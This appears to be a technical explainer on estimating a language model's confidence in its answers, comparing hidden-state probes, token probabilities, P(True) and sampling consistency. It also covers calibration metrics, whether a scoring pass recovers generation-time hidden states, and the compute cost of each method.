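# Estimating a language model's confidence from its hidden states after it has answered

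## Confidence, hidden states and probes

A language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time, by computing how probable each possible next piece is. Its wrong answers tend to be as fluent as its right ones, so readers can tell little from the wording about whether an answer is correct. Confidence estimation gives each answer a confidence score, which is an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the answer is correct. A person or a program can then use the scores to decide which answers to use and which to check.

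One way to get such a number is to use the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes for every piece of the text at every stage of processing. Researchers can run the model once over a question and its finished answer, without generating a new answer (a scoring pass). They then give some of the resulting hidden states to a probe, a small classifier they have trained to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The language model's weights do not change.

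### From a question to its hidden states

Suppose a language model is asked "Who was the first president of the United States?" and answers "George Washington". The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. We assume here that the answer is two tokens, "George" and "Washington". The model replaces each token of the question and answer with a vector (a list of numbers) and sends these vectors through a stack of layers.

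*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, updates a token's vector by addition. An attention block adds information from the vectors of that token and the tokens before it. A feedforward block then adds the result of a further calculation on that token's vector alone. The resulting vector is the token's hidden state for that layer. Qwen3-VL-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, has 36 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers (*Grounded or Guessing?*, 2026), which makes about 147,000 numbers for a single token.

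Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so in the answer "George Washington", the hidden state for "George" cannot depend on "Washington". The hidden state for the last token is the first that can depend on the whole answer, and many probes use it. Others use pooling, which combines the hidden states of several tokens into one vector, for example by averaging.

The model computes next-token probabilities from the final layer's hidden state at the last token. As *VISIT* (2023) describes, the model normalises this state, multiplies it by a matrix to get one score for every entry in the vocabulary, and applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. In the example, the state at the last token of the prompt yields a probability for "George", and the state at "George" yields one for "Washington". If these were 0.9 and 0.95 (invented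 figures), the probability of the whole answer, called the sequence probability, would be 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

### Four sources of a score

The figure of 0.855 is the probability of producing this exact text, but a user wants the probability that the text is right. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) defines confidence as the probability that the generated answer is correct, given the question and this particular response, and distinguishes it from the sequence probability. A correct answer can have a low sequence probability because the probability is split among several correct answers. For example, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) points out that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" can both answer the same question. A wrong answer can also have a high probability,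 because after an error in its reasoning a model may assign a probability close to 1 to the wrong conclusion that follows.

Length and word frequency also distort the probability a model assigns to a sentence. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) reports a model that assigned a probability about 400,000 times higher to the false sentence "Humans don't need water" than to the true sentence "H2O is water, which is essential for humans".

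Token probabilities are still a natural place to start, since the model computes them anyway. Ma and colleagues compared ways to combine them, using either the plain average or the geometric mean (the product, corrected for length, which is about 0.92 in the Washington example) and either the whole response or only the final answer's tokens. On mathematical questions, scores from the whole response matched accuracy better than scores from the answer tokens alone for every model and dataset, although the margins of error overlapped in some cases.

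Researchers also use the model's own statement of its confidence, which they collect in two forms. For verbalised confidence, the prompt in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model the question and its full response and requests a number from 0 to 100, which the researchers divide by 100. For P(True), researchers show the same material but offer two options, (A) True and (B) False, and take the next-token probability of A. Some, including Ma and colleagues, divide this by the combined probability of A and B, while *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* uses the probability of A alone. P(True) can take any value the softmax produces, whereas a model that writes out its confidence may tend to repeat the same number. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters give a near-maximum figure more than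 90% of the time when the prompt just asks for a percentage, whether or not they are right.

Sampling consistency estimates confidence without asking the model to assess itself. The researcher asks the model the same question m times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) defines an answer's score as the share of samples that match it, with m = 20 as an example. If 14 of 20 samples name George Washington, that answer scores 0.7. The score measures stability, so a model that makes the same mistake twenty times gets a perfect score. A model that solves a programming problem in many different correct ways may look unsure, a pattern that Kadavath and colleagues found in their larger models. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) notes that the score also reflects the question more than it reflects any one response,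 so two responses that reach the same answer, one by sound reasoning and one by luck, get the same score.

That leaves the probe. In its simplest form it is a logistic regression,

score = σ(w · h + b),

where h is a hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers there are 4,097 values to learn. The researcher learns them from answers that already carry a correctness label, a mark of right or wrong. This need for labels separates the probe from the other sources, which can produce a number for the first question anyone asks.

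These measures of confidence can change in different ways over the same conversation. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, measured verbalised confidence, length-corrected sequence probability, P(True) and a final-layer probe on the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, before and after a follow-up message from the user. Verbalised confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when accuracy did not, while sequence probability often rose on the same turns. The probe's score rose both for answers that stayed wrong and for answers that the user's message had corrected. P(True) hardly changed unless the user proposed a wrong answer. Two papers that report "confidence" may therefore be reporting quite different quantities.

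### Ranking answers and stating probabilities

A good confidence score has both discrimination and calibration, which are easily confused. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. Calibration is how closely the scores, read as probabilities, match the share of answers that are correct. To illustrate both, suppose five answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and only the first, second and fourth are correct.

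The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Here three correct and two incorrect answers make six pairs. Five pairs are in the right order and one is not, because its correct answer scores 0.4 and its incorrect answer scores 0.7, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by ten would leave it at 5/6, even though the highest stated probability would then be 9%.

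Calibration concerns exactly what AUROC ignores. If a method gives 100 answers a score of 0.8 and 60 of them are correct, it has promised 80% and delivered 60%, a calibration gap of 0.2. Expected calibration error, or ECE, extends this to a whole range of scores. One sorts the answers into bins by score, finds the gap between average score and share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

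ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share correct in bin − average score in bin|.

If we add another 100 answers to the 100 above, each with a score of 0.3, and 30 of them are correct, the gap between score and accuracy for the new answers is zero. The ECE of all 200 answers is then 0.1.

With little data, ECE depends heavily on the choice of bins. The five answers have an average score of 0.6 and three of them are correct, so with a single bin their ECE is 0. With ten bins of equal width, each answer falls in its own bin and the ECE is 0.36. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used ten of equal width. Small differences in ECE between papers that use different bins are therefore not very informative.

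Neither quality guarantees the other. Giving all five answers a score of 0.6 would be perfectly calibrated for this set but useless for choosing among them, with an AUROC of 0.5. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a case where two confidence scores for a model that forecasts events ranked its forecasts about equally well but differed in calibration. A probe had an AUROC of 0.756 and the model's verbalised confidence had 0.758, but the probe's ECE was 0.044, against 0.093 for verbalised confidence, which tended to be too high when it exceeded 0.5. Either score would have worked for discarding the worst forecasts, but the probe would have been better for placing bets.

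The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. It is the average squared distance between each answer's score and its outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. For the five answers, the squared distances are 0.01, 0.04, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.04, which average to 0.188. A constant score of 0.6 would get 0.24, and a constant 0.5 always gets 0.25. On very hard tasks, where nearly every answer is wrong, a method can get a good Brier score by scoring everything close to zero. If 5% of answers are correct, a constant score of 0.05 gets a Brier score below 0.05, even though it doesn't show which answers to trust. Kadavath and colleagues ran into this problem with their smaller models.

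The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) is closer to how people use these scores, because it measures what happens to the error when a system discards its least confident answers first. Malinin and Gales define it in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) by comparing three curves of the error that remains as the system rejects more answers. Random rejection gives, on average, a straight line down to zero. An "oracle" rejects every wrong answer before any right one. The actual score's curve usually lies between these two. PRR is the area between the score's curve and the random line, divided by the area between the oracle's curve and the random line. For the five answers these areas are 0.08 and 0.12, so PRR is 2/3. Random rejection would get 0, and a score that ranks answers worse than chance gets a negative PRR.

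With plain right-or-wrong labels, PRR in this form equals 2 × AUROC − 1. It is useful when quality comes in degrees, as in translation or summarising, which AUROC cannot handle directly. Conventions for computing PRR vary. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tracks the average quality of the answers that remain. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) does the same over the full range of rejection, while *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) stops at 50%, on the grounds that rejecting more would be impractical for most real systems. Under the average-quality convention, the same scores for the five answers give a PRR of about 0.75 over the full range and about 0.52 over the first half.

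The choice of measure can change which source of confidence looks best. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared sampling consistency, verbalised confidence and P(True) for the model gpt-4.1-mini on 50 questions from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Sampling consistency had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, against 0.21 for verbalised confidence and 0.19 for P(True). But verbalised confidence did better than sampling consistency on the error rate among the answers kept. The sample was too small to settle which is better, and the differences lay within wide margins of error. In another study, the gap is too large for these problems to matter. On questions about tables, with the model Llama-3.3-70B, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.522 for verbalised confidence, 0.568 for P(True) and 0.752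 for sampling consistency.

### Self-evaluation and SAPLMA

P(True) comes from Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, story completion, word problems and programming. When the largest model gave one of its own answers a P(True) above 0.5, that answer was far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. Without worked examples in the prompt, the probabilities were poor and tended to be near 50%. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less so for long answers such as programs.

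The same paper introduced P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, which is estimated from the question before the model proposes an answer. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, marked them right or wrong, and trained an added output on top of the model to predict the result. This resembles a probe, but they fine-tuned the entire model along with the new output, so the hidden states also changed during training. The AUROC was 0.864 on new trivia questions and 0.606 on story completion, which was not in the training data. Adding story completion to the training data raised the AUROC on that task to 0.853.

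Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) measures only how hard a question is in general. They trained it separately on two models, A and B, which had different training data, and compared its values on questions that only one of the two answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions only B got right and 0.409 on those only A got right. So some of the signal is specific to the model, but the gaps are modest, at about six points.

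Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier, SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations), on the hidden states of a model whose weights stay fixed. They reasoned that a model needs some internal record of whether a sentence is true to predict what follows, since text that continues "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to call it an old misconception. They also explained why a model might produce a falsehood that a classifier could then detect from its hidden states. A model generates one token at a time and doesn't go back to revise. Once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", it has few good ways to finish the sentence, and GPT-4 finished it with the false claim that Pluto is the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system.

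Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements, to train their classifier, SAPLMA. They ran each statement through one of two models, OPT-6.7b or LLAMA2-7b, and took the hidden state at the final word. SAPLMA is a little larger than a logistic regression, with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. They always tested it on a topic left out of the training, so that it could not succeed by learning facts about that topic.

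OPT-6.7b and LLAMA2-7b each have 32 layers, and the researchers trained a separate classifier on each of five layers (the 16th, 20th, 24th, 28th and last). Half of the statements were true, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was highest at the 20th layer for OPT-6.7b (71%) and at the 16th for LLAMA2-7b (83%). It was lowest at the last layer for both models, at 64% and 71% respectively. Asking OPT-6.7b directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt, gave about 54%. The paper's headline range of 71% to 83% uses the best of the five layers for each model, which makes the method look slightly better than it is.

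The test closest to scoring a model's own answers was much smaller. Azaria and Mitchell had OPT-6.7b write its own sentences, and three people fact-checked the 245 that made factual claims. This time SAPLMA did best with the 28th layer, which gave an accuracy of 64% and an AUROC of 0.76, while the last layer gave 62% and 0.76. Azaria and Mitchell had no good explanation for why the best layer had changed. Accuracy was low partly because SAPLMA's scores were too high, so it called about 70% of the sentences true when just under half were. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.88, a value chosen using part of the data, increased accuracy on the remaining sentences to 71%. The scores were better at ranking the sentences than at giving the probability that each was true, which is a common calibration problem.

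Later papers do not always describe this experiment accurately. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) lists the five layers correctly, but Srey and colleagues cite SAPLMA among early evidence that information about truth is "linearly accessible from final-layer hidden states". SAPLMA was a nonlinear classifier, and on the statements that Azaria and Mitchell collected, the final layer was the weakest of the five for both models.

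## Whether one pass over a finished answer recovers the original hidden states

Programs that run language models usually keep the text of an answer and discard the hidden states behind it. Saving the states can take a lot of space. According to *Sampler Replay* (2026), the normalised final-layer state takes 5 KiB per token for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, but a batch of 256 long responses can produce 370 GiB if the program saves the states at every layer. A scoring pass avoids this storage by recomputing the states when needed. If the probe is meant to read the states the model had while writing, the recomputed states have to match them, and there is a short argument that they should.

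### Why the states should match

No token can attend to later ones, so the model computes its states for "George" from the same inputs during generation, when "Washington" does not yet exist, and in a scoring pass, when "Washington" is present from the start.

Random sampling doesn't prevent one pass over the finished answer from recovering the original hidden states. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) describes how each output token becomes the next input. The random draw determines the next token but doesn't change any state the model has already computed, so once the chosen tokens are recorded, there is no randomness left to reproduce.

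What remains is a fixed calculation. For any one layer, the hidden state at position t is

h_t = f(x₁, …, x_t; θ),

where x₁ to x_t are the tokens so far and θ stands for the model's weights. Generation works this out one token at a time and keeps intermediate results for the earlier tokens in a store called the key-value (KV) cache. The scoring pass works it out for all the tokens at once. Both evaluate the same f, so the same tokens and the same weights should give the same states, apart from rounding.

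Generation may not compute the last token's state, because it computes a token's state only when that token is fed back into the model. Here, the model had to process "Washington" before it could end the answer, so generation had already computed that state. If a length limit had cut the answer off right after "Washington", the scoring pass would have computed the state for the first time.

Adding text after the answer does not change the answer's hidden states, but it does create new ones. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, adds a prompt to elicit the model's confidence in its finished answer, and trains probes on the hidden state at the end of that prompt. Such a probe may work well, but its input is a state that did not exist while the model was answering.

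The argument also assumes that each step passes only tokens to the next. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a model in which each step also receives the previous token's hidden state. The saved tokens do not contain that state, so an ordinary pass gives different results. Three passes in a row brought the cached values to within about 1.2% of the originals. A pass that used the real recorded states was still about 1% off, so rounding probably caused most of the remaining error.

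A mismatch between the recomputed and original hidden states doesn't matter for a probe that is trained and used only on scoring passes, as long as those passes are consistent with each other. It does matter if the probe was trained on states from generation, or if someone wants to make a claim about the model's internal state while it was answering.

### Running the pass

*The Geometry of Thought* (2026) sets out a procedure of this kind, in which the researchers first generate a completion and then run the model once over the prompt and completion together. With the record-keeping it needs, the procedure is:

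1. During generation, save the token ids (each token's number in the vocabulary) for the prompt and the answer, and note the exact version of the model.
2. Rebuild the prompt, including the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), any earlier turns and the chat template, which is the set of markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends.
3. Append the saved answer ids. Do not convert the answer's text back into tokens.
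4. Run one forward pass without sampling anything.
5. Keep the states at the answer positions.

It is easy to miscount positions in the last step. If the prompt has 20 tokens and the count starts at zero, the prompt ends at position 19, "George" is at 20, and "Washington" is at 21. The model computed the probability of "George" from the state at position 19, the last token of the prompt.

Project DMX's *Beyond Hidden States* notes that the documented method for extracting hidden states in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, saves only the states of prompt tokens. To get the answer's states, users have to submit the question and answer together as a new prompt. vLLM's *extract hidden states* example returns the token ids with the states, so users can easily check that the states belong to the right sequence.

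A second pass can also easily read the wrong layer. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026), the state that one library labels as block 11 is number 12 in Hugging Face's list, because that list starts with the input embedding. "Final layer" can also mean the state before or after normalisation. Kazei's saved "layer 28" for Qwen3-1.7B is the final state after normalisation, while other parts of the same project use the state before it. A probe trained on one would receive quite different numbers from the other. *Before the Choice* (2026) guards against this by saving both versions and using each to rebuild the model's next-token scores, which must match the real ones within a set tolerance.

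### When the tokens or the context differ

Many records contain only text, and the same text can come from different tokens. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (Dong and Qin, 2026) gives the example of "The", which is a single token in the vocabulary of the Qwen2.5 models but can also be "T" followed by "he". If a model generates the two pieces separately, converting the text back into tokens will give the single token instead. The hidden states before that point are still right, but from there on they are computed from a token sequence that the model never produced.

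Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. *Look It Up* (2026) cites work by Yan and Murawaki on Llama 2 7B in which fewer than 0.3% of tokens were typically inconsistent, yet 33.6% of 200-token texts contained at least one. These figures are compatible, since independent errors at a rate of 0.2% per token would affect about a third of such texts. Dong and Qin found much lower rates when they decoded and re-encoded responses from four models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 4% to 5% of responses from Qwen2.5-0.5B changed. In every other setting no more than 0.39% did, and a response that changed differed in 2.6 tokens on average. The problem would rarely affect a two-token answer like "George Washington" but could easily affect a long chain of reasoning, and saving the token ids avoids it altogether.

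The prompt must be reproduced as carefully as the answer. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) points out that a chat log is not an exact record of what the model received, since the template can format earlier messages differently the next time it is applied. Dong and Qin tested this on six conversations they constructed, and reapplying the template left the text unchanged in only two. Chat services can also rebuild the prompt from text at every turn. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes control markers that had leaked into a model's text and came back on the next turn as ordinary characters instead of single reserved tokens.

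A missing system prompt or dialogue history does more damage because it comes before the whole answer. Every answer token could attend to it during generation, so leaving it out can change every answer state, even if the answer's token ids were saved exactly. This argument doesn't limit the size of the change, which depends on how much the model was using the missing text.

Hidden reasoning causes the same problem and is easy to overlook. Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers "George Washington", and the log keeps only the answer. A scoring pass over the question and answer then computes hidden states without the reasoning in context. Those states may still help predict whether the answer is right, but they are not the ones the model had when it reached its answer. Adding a summary of the reasoning would not restore the original states either. *Stage-Replay Divergence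 Follows the KV Cache* (2026) concludes more generally that a replay measures only the reconstructed state until someone has compared that state with one saved from the live run.

### When the weights or the arithmetic differ

If the developer has updated the model, θ has changed and the argument no longer applies. Nor does it apply when one model reads another model's answers. In *Checkpoint Reload Explains Most of the Measured State Gap* (2026), which used a small model with states of 128 numbers, recomputed states differed from stored ones mostly because the researchers had accidentally loaded a different saved copy of the weights.

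In one training run, a linear probe explained 90.8% of the variance in its target from the stored hidden states, 90.8% from states recomputed with the right weights, and 90.4% from states recomputed with the wrong weights. A probe's good performance on recomputed states is therefore weak evidence that they match the original states.

Rounding is a less serious problem but almost impossible to avoid. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they are added can change the total. With three significant digits, for example, (1000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1000, because each 4 is rounded away, while 1000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1010. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces differences between runs of the same language model to this effect. It is worse in the 16-bit formats that most models use (BF16 and FP16) than in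 32-bit FP32.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) identifies two things that can change the order of additions. Different programs implement the same operation differently, and a single program may split up its sums differently when the batch size (the number of requests it handles together) changes. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis in which the company Thinking Machines calls varying batch size the main reason language model services give different outputs for the same input. So the numbers computed for an answer can depend slightly on how busy the server was.

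Most of the measurements come from reinforcement learning. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) explains that one program commonly generates the responses and another recomputes their token probabilities with the same weights, which is effectively a scoring pass. Researchers in this field compare log-probabilities rather than hidden states, but the model computes log-probabilities directly from the final-layer state, so they are a reasonable guide to how closely the hidden states match.

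The typical gap is small. For Qwen3-4B, *Relax* (2026) reports an average gap in log-probability of 0.0122 with BF16 and 0.0016 with FP16. A gap of 0.0122 would change a probability of 0.90 to about 0.91 or 0.89. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) reports that the BF16 gap grows with the length of the response.

The mismatch is much larger for some tokens than it is on average. *ScaleRLT* (Lu, Ni and Li, 2026) compared generation with a later pass over the same tokens for Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its layers four times per token. Log-probabilities differed by at most 0.001 in FP32 but by as much as 1.6 in BF16, a factor of about five in probability. A probe that reads one token's state is more exposed to such outliers than one that averages over the answer.

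The same experiments provide the best evidence that the tokens and weights determine the result when the arithmetic is held fixed. When Lu and colleagues used the same batches, order of steps and low-level code as the original generation, they reproduced every log-probability exactly, in all 167 tests in FP32 and all 28 in BF16. The differences returned when they used different low-level code, or when they replayed requests alone that had originally shared a batch.

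Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They compared FP16 generation with and without a KV cache and report hidden states that barely resemble each other, with a cosine similarity of 0.015 in the first layer of Mistral-7B. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) But each method generated its own text, and in most runs the two texts diverged at the first token. They therefore appear to have compared states for different tokens, which would not be expected to match. In their FP32 control, the two methods chose the same tokens every time, which fits the rounding explanation.

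In mixture-of-experts models, layers contain many alternative feedforward blocks, called "experts", and a router sends each token to a few of them. *Miles v0.1* (2026) explains that a tiny numerical difference can change the router's choice, so that the token goes through different experts. To prevent this, *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) records the router's choices during generation and reuses them in the later pass.

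A probe can still work when the model's precision is deliberately changed. *DECK* (2026) ran the same saved questions and answers through Llama-3-8B twice, once with its weights compressed to 4 bits and once in FP16. The final-layer states from the two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, and the probe gave much the same results on both.

Generating the answer again at a different precision is far riskier. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) found in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that 49% to 100% of answers changed between BF16 and FP16, even though the models always picked the most probable token. For Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, the final answer switched between right and wrong on 19% of the questions. Regenerating could therefore pair the first answer's correctness label with the hidden states of a different answer.

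### A re-reading that failed

Tran, who compared four confidence measures over the course of a conversation, tried re-reading answers with the dialogue history removed but could not get it to work. To check the method, Tran re-scored the first-turn answers and compared the results with the states stored during the original experiment. First-turn answers have no dialogue history to remove, so their states should have matched.

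In Tran's work, one pass over the finished answer did not recover the original hidden states closely enough. Tran had required a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 between the recomputed and original states but got 0.81, even after reusing the token ids from generation. Tran called the planned test uninterpretable and drew no conclusion from it.

This is a large mismatch. Two vectors of the same length with a cosine similarity of 0.81 differ by 62% of that length. The required similarity of 0.95 would allow a difference of 32%, so the requirement was already lenient. Rounding is an unlikely explanation, because compressing a model to 4 bits gave 0.98 in the *DECK* experiment, although that was a different setup. Reusing the token ids rules out re-tokenisation of the answer.

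Several explanations remain. The rebuilt prompt may have differed from the original, for example in its system prompt or template. One state may have been taken before the final normalisation and the other after it. Tran's probe also uses the mean over the answer, and the two means may have covered different tokens. The choice of tokens can make a large difference. In Tran's experiments, Llama-3-8B ran on past the end of its answer and repeated itself. When Tran cut off the extra text, the average rise in the probe's score on one set of persistent errors fell from 0.865 to 0.333.

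Tran's main text gives no cause for the failed check, so the failure is not evidence for or against the equivalence argument, which covers only passes with identical inputs. The failure does show that having the answer's token ids is not enough to recover the original hidden states.

### A check on a small sample

Anyone who can run the model and save some hidden states during generation can check whether one pass over the finished answer recovers them in their own setup. Fifty answers should be enough to catch large errors, if they include the longest answers and conversations the probe will score.

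1. Generate the answers in the usual way, saving the token ids and the hidden states as the model produces them.
2. Rebuild each input from the records that will be available later, and compare its ids with the saved ones before running anything.
3. Run the scoring pass twice. The difference between the two runs shows how much noise the pass has by itself.
4. For each answer token, compute the cosine similarity between the stored state h and the recomputed state h′, and the relative error ‖h − h′‖ / ‖h‖, which is the length of the difference divided by the length of the original.
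5. Give both sets of states to the probe and compare the scores answer by answer. An unchanged AUROC is not enough, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

Comparing each stored state with the recomputed state of an unrelated answer also helps, because hidden states can share a large component whatever the text. If unrelated answers already reach a cosine similarity of 0.9, a similarity of 0.95 is weak evidence that the pass recovered the original state.

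In *Shared Emotion Geometry*, the vectors from the two libraries matched closely, with an average cosine similarity of 0.999998. *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents a tool for running probes during generation, uses a strict FP32 test that requires the hidden states from Hugging Face and vLLM to agree at every token with a relative error of at most 0.001. Reading the wrong values inside the layer gives an error of around 1, so the test easily distinguishes that mistake from rounding. BF16 needs a looser threshold, and the change in the probe's score is the better guide to how much error is acceptable.

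If the check fails, the point where the mismatch begins helps identify the cause. A large error from the first answer token onwards suggests a different prompt, different weights or the wrong layer, while one that starts partway through suggests a changed token. Repeating both the generation and the scoring pass in FP32 will show whether rounding is the cause, since a mismatch due to rounding should almost disappear.

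## What is saved by not generating again

If a scoring pass gives usable hidden states, its main advantage is speed. The usual alternative, sampling consistency, requires generating new answers to the same question, and a language model generates tokens much more slowly than it processes existing text.

### Why writing is slower than reading

A model generates one token at a time, so a 300-token answer takes about 300 forward passes in sequence, while a scoring pass processes all the tokens in parallel. Engineers call the parallel processing prefill and the token-by-token generation decoding.

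The amount of arithmetic per token is about the same in both. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, puts it at roughly 2N operations for a model with N parameters, or one multiplication and one addition per weight. By Singh's formula, attention to earlier tokens adds only about 1.6% at the 500th token for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

The difference in speed comes from the time it takes to read the weights from memory. The chip has to fetch all of them on every pass, and in decoding each pass processes only one token. An 8-billion-parameter model stored in 16 bits has 16 GB of weights. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, reads about 3.35 TB per second, so each decoding step takes at least 4.8 milliseconds and 300 steps take at least 1.4 seconds. Singh calculates that decoding one sequence at a time uses about 1/295 of the chip's arithmetic capacity. Epoch AI's *Inference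 Economics of Language Models* gives a minimum of 24 milliseconds per token for a model that fills the H100's 80 GB of memory.

A scoring pass fetches the weights once and uses them for every token. At the H100's peak speed of about 990 trillion operations per second, a pass over 500 tokens would take about 8 milliseconds. Real passes are slower, and *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) notes that an 8-billion-parameter model handling few requests doesn't fully use the chip even during prefill.

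Measurements on small devices show a narrower gap. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) tested models that take both images and text, and found that writing a token took 11 to 39 times as long as reading one. At those rates, reading 500 tokens takes as long as writing about 13 to 45.

Speculative decoding narrows the gap somewhat. A small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which is fast for the same reason a scoring pass is fast. Epoch AI reports that this can double the speed of generation.

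### The cost of scoring one answer

For a model with 8 billion parameters, each token requires 2 × 8 billion = 16 billion operations. With a 200-token prompt and a 300-token answer, one pass over all 500 tokens requires 8 trillion operations. Generating ten new answers of the same length requires about 51 trillion, even if the program processes the prompt once and shares the result among them, because the model must still process 200 + 10 × 300 = 3,200 tokens.

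The table compares these with other ways to score the same answer, assuming that the question "is this answer true?" and its options take 50 tokens in total.

| Extra work after the answer exists | Tokens processed | Operations | Steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on states saved during generation | 0 | almost none | 0 |
| Token probabilities saved during generation | 0 | almost none | 0 |
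| P(True), with the KV cache still in memory | 50 | 0.8 trillion | 1 |
| Scoring pass, then a probe or token probabilities | 500 | 8 trillion | 1 |
| Scoring pass with the P(True) question added | 550 | 8.8 trillion | 1 |
| Ten new answers, sharing the prompt | 3,200 | 51 trillion | 300 |
| Ten new answers, each reprocessing the prompt | 5,000 | 80 trillion | 300 |

The probe itself barely registers. A logistic regression on 4,096 numbers takes about 8,000 operations, a billionth of the cost of the pass.

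The saving depends heavily on the lengths involved. With a prompt of P tokens, an answer of A tokens and m new samples that share the prompt, sampling costs

(P + mA) / (P + A)

times as much as a scoring pass. This is 6.4 in the example. For 10,000 tokens of reasoning after the same prompt it is 9.8. But for a 100-token answer about a 5,000-token document it is only about 1.2, because nearly all the work in either case is reading the document. The scoring pass would still finish sooner, since sampling needs 100 steps in sequence.

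The time saved also depends on how busy the server is. On an idle chip, ten samples take little longer than one because they can run in parallel and share each fetch of the weights. The ten answers in the example would take about 1.4 seconds, against perhaps 10 milliseconds for the scoring pass. A busy server already fills its chips by running many requests together. Singh calculates that an H100 running about 295 short sequences at once reaches the point where arithmetic, rather than fetching weights, limits its speed. On such a server, the saving is closer to the ratio of operations, 6.4, than to the much larger ratio of waiting times.

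Energy use follows a similar pattern. *The Cost of Context* (2026) describes prefill as drawing high power briefly and decoding as drawing less power for much longer. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* found that average power stayed the same across inputs, which would make energy use proportional to time.

### Scoring the answer that the user received

Sampling again also produces new answers rather than examining the recorded one. Suppose a model once told a user that the first US president was John Adams. Ten new samples that all name George Washington are good evidence against that answer, but only because someone can compare the names. They would not reveal an error halfway through the recorded reasoning, whereas a scoring pass processes that text directly.

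Sampled answers are harder to compare when they are longer. Ten biographies of the same person will not match word for word, so a sampling method has to check each claim in one biography against the others, usually with further calls to a model.

In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han and colleagues (2025) trained small probes to predict from hidden states whether the content of long answers was factual, and compared them with methods that draw many samples. They tested open models of up to 405 billion parameters. The probes needed one answer from the model and did about as well as the sampling methods, with up to 100 times fewer operations.

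Han and colleagues also used smaller open models to read text that other models had written, and the probes still worked. The method can therefore be used on text from models whose weights are secret. It can also save compute, since passing the same 500 tokens through an 8-billion-parameter model takes about a fiftieth of the compute needed for a 405-billion-parameter one. The score reflects what the smaller model computes from the text, so it can't show that the writing model's own hidden states indicated whether the answer was right.

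### Using states from the original generation

If the program saves the right hidden states while the model is writing, it needs no scoring pass. Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, save states this way to choose among several solutions to a mathematical problem. The model writes eight solutions, and the program saves the final-layer state at the end of each reasoning step, identifying steps mainly by line breaks. A small transformer with about 2 million parameters, the hidden-state reward model (HSRM), scores each solution from its saved states, and the program returns the solution with the highest score.

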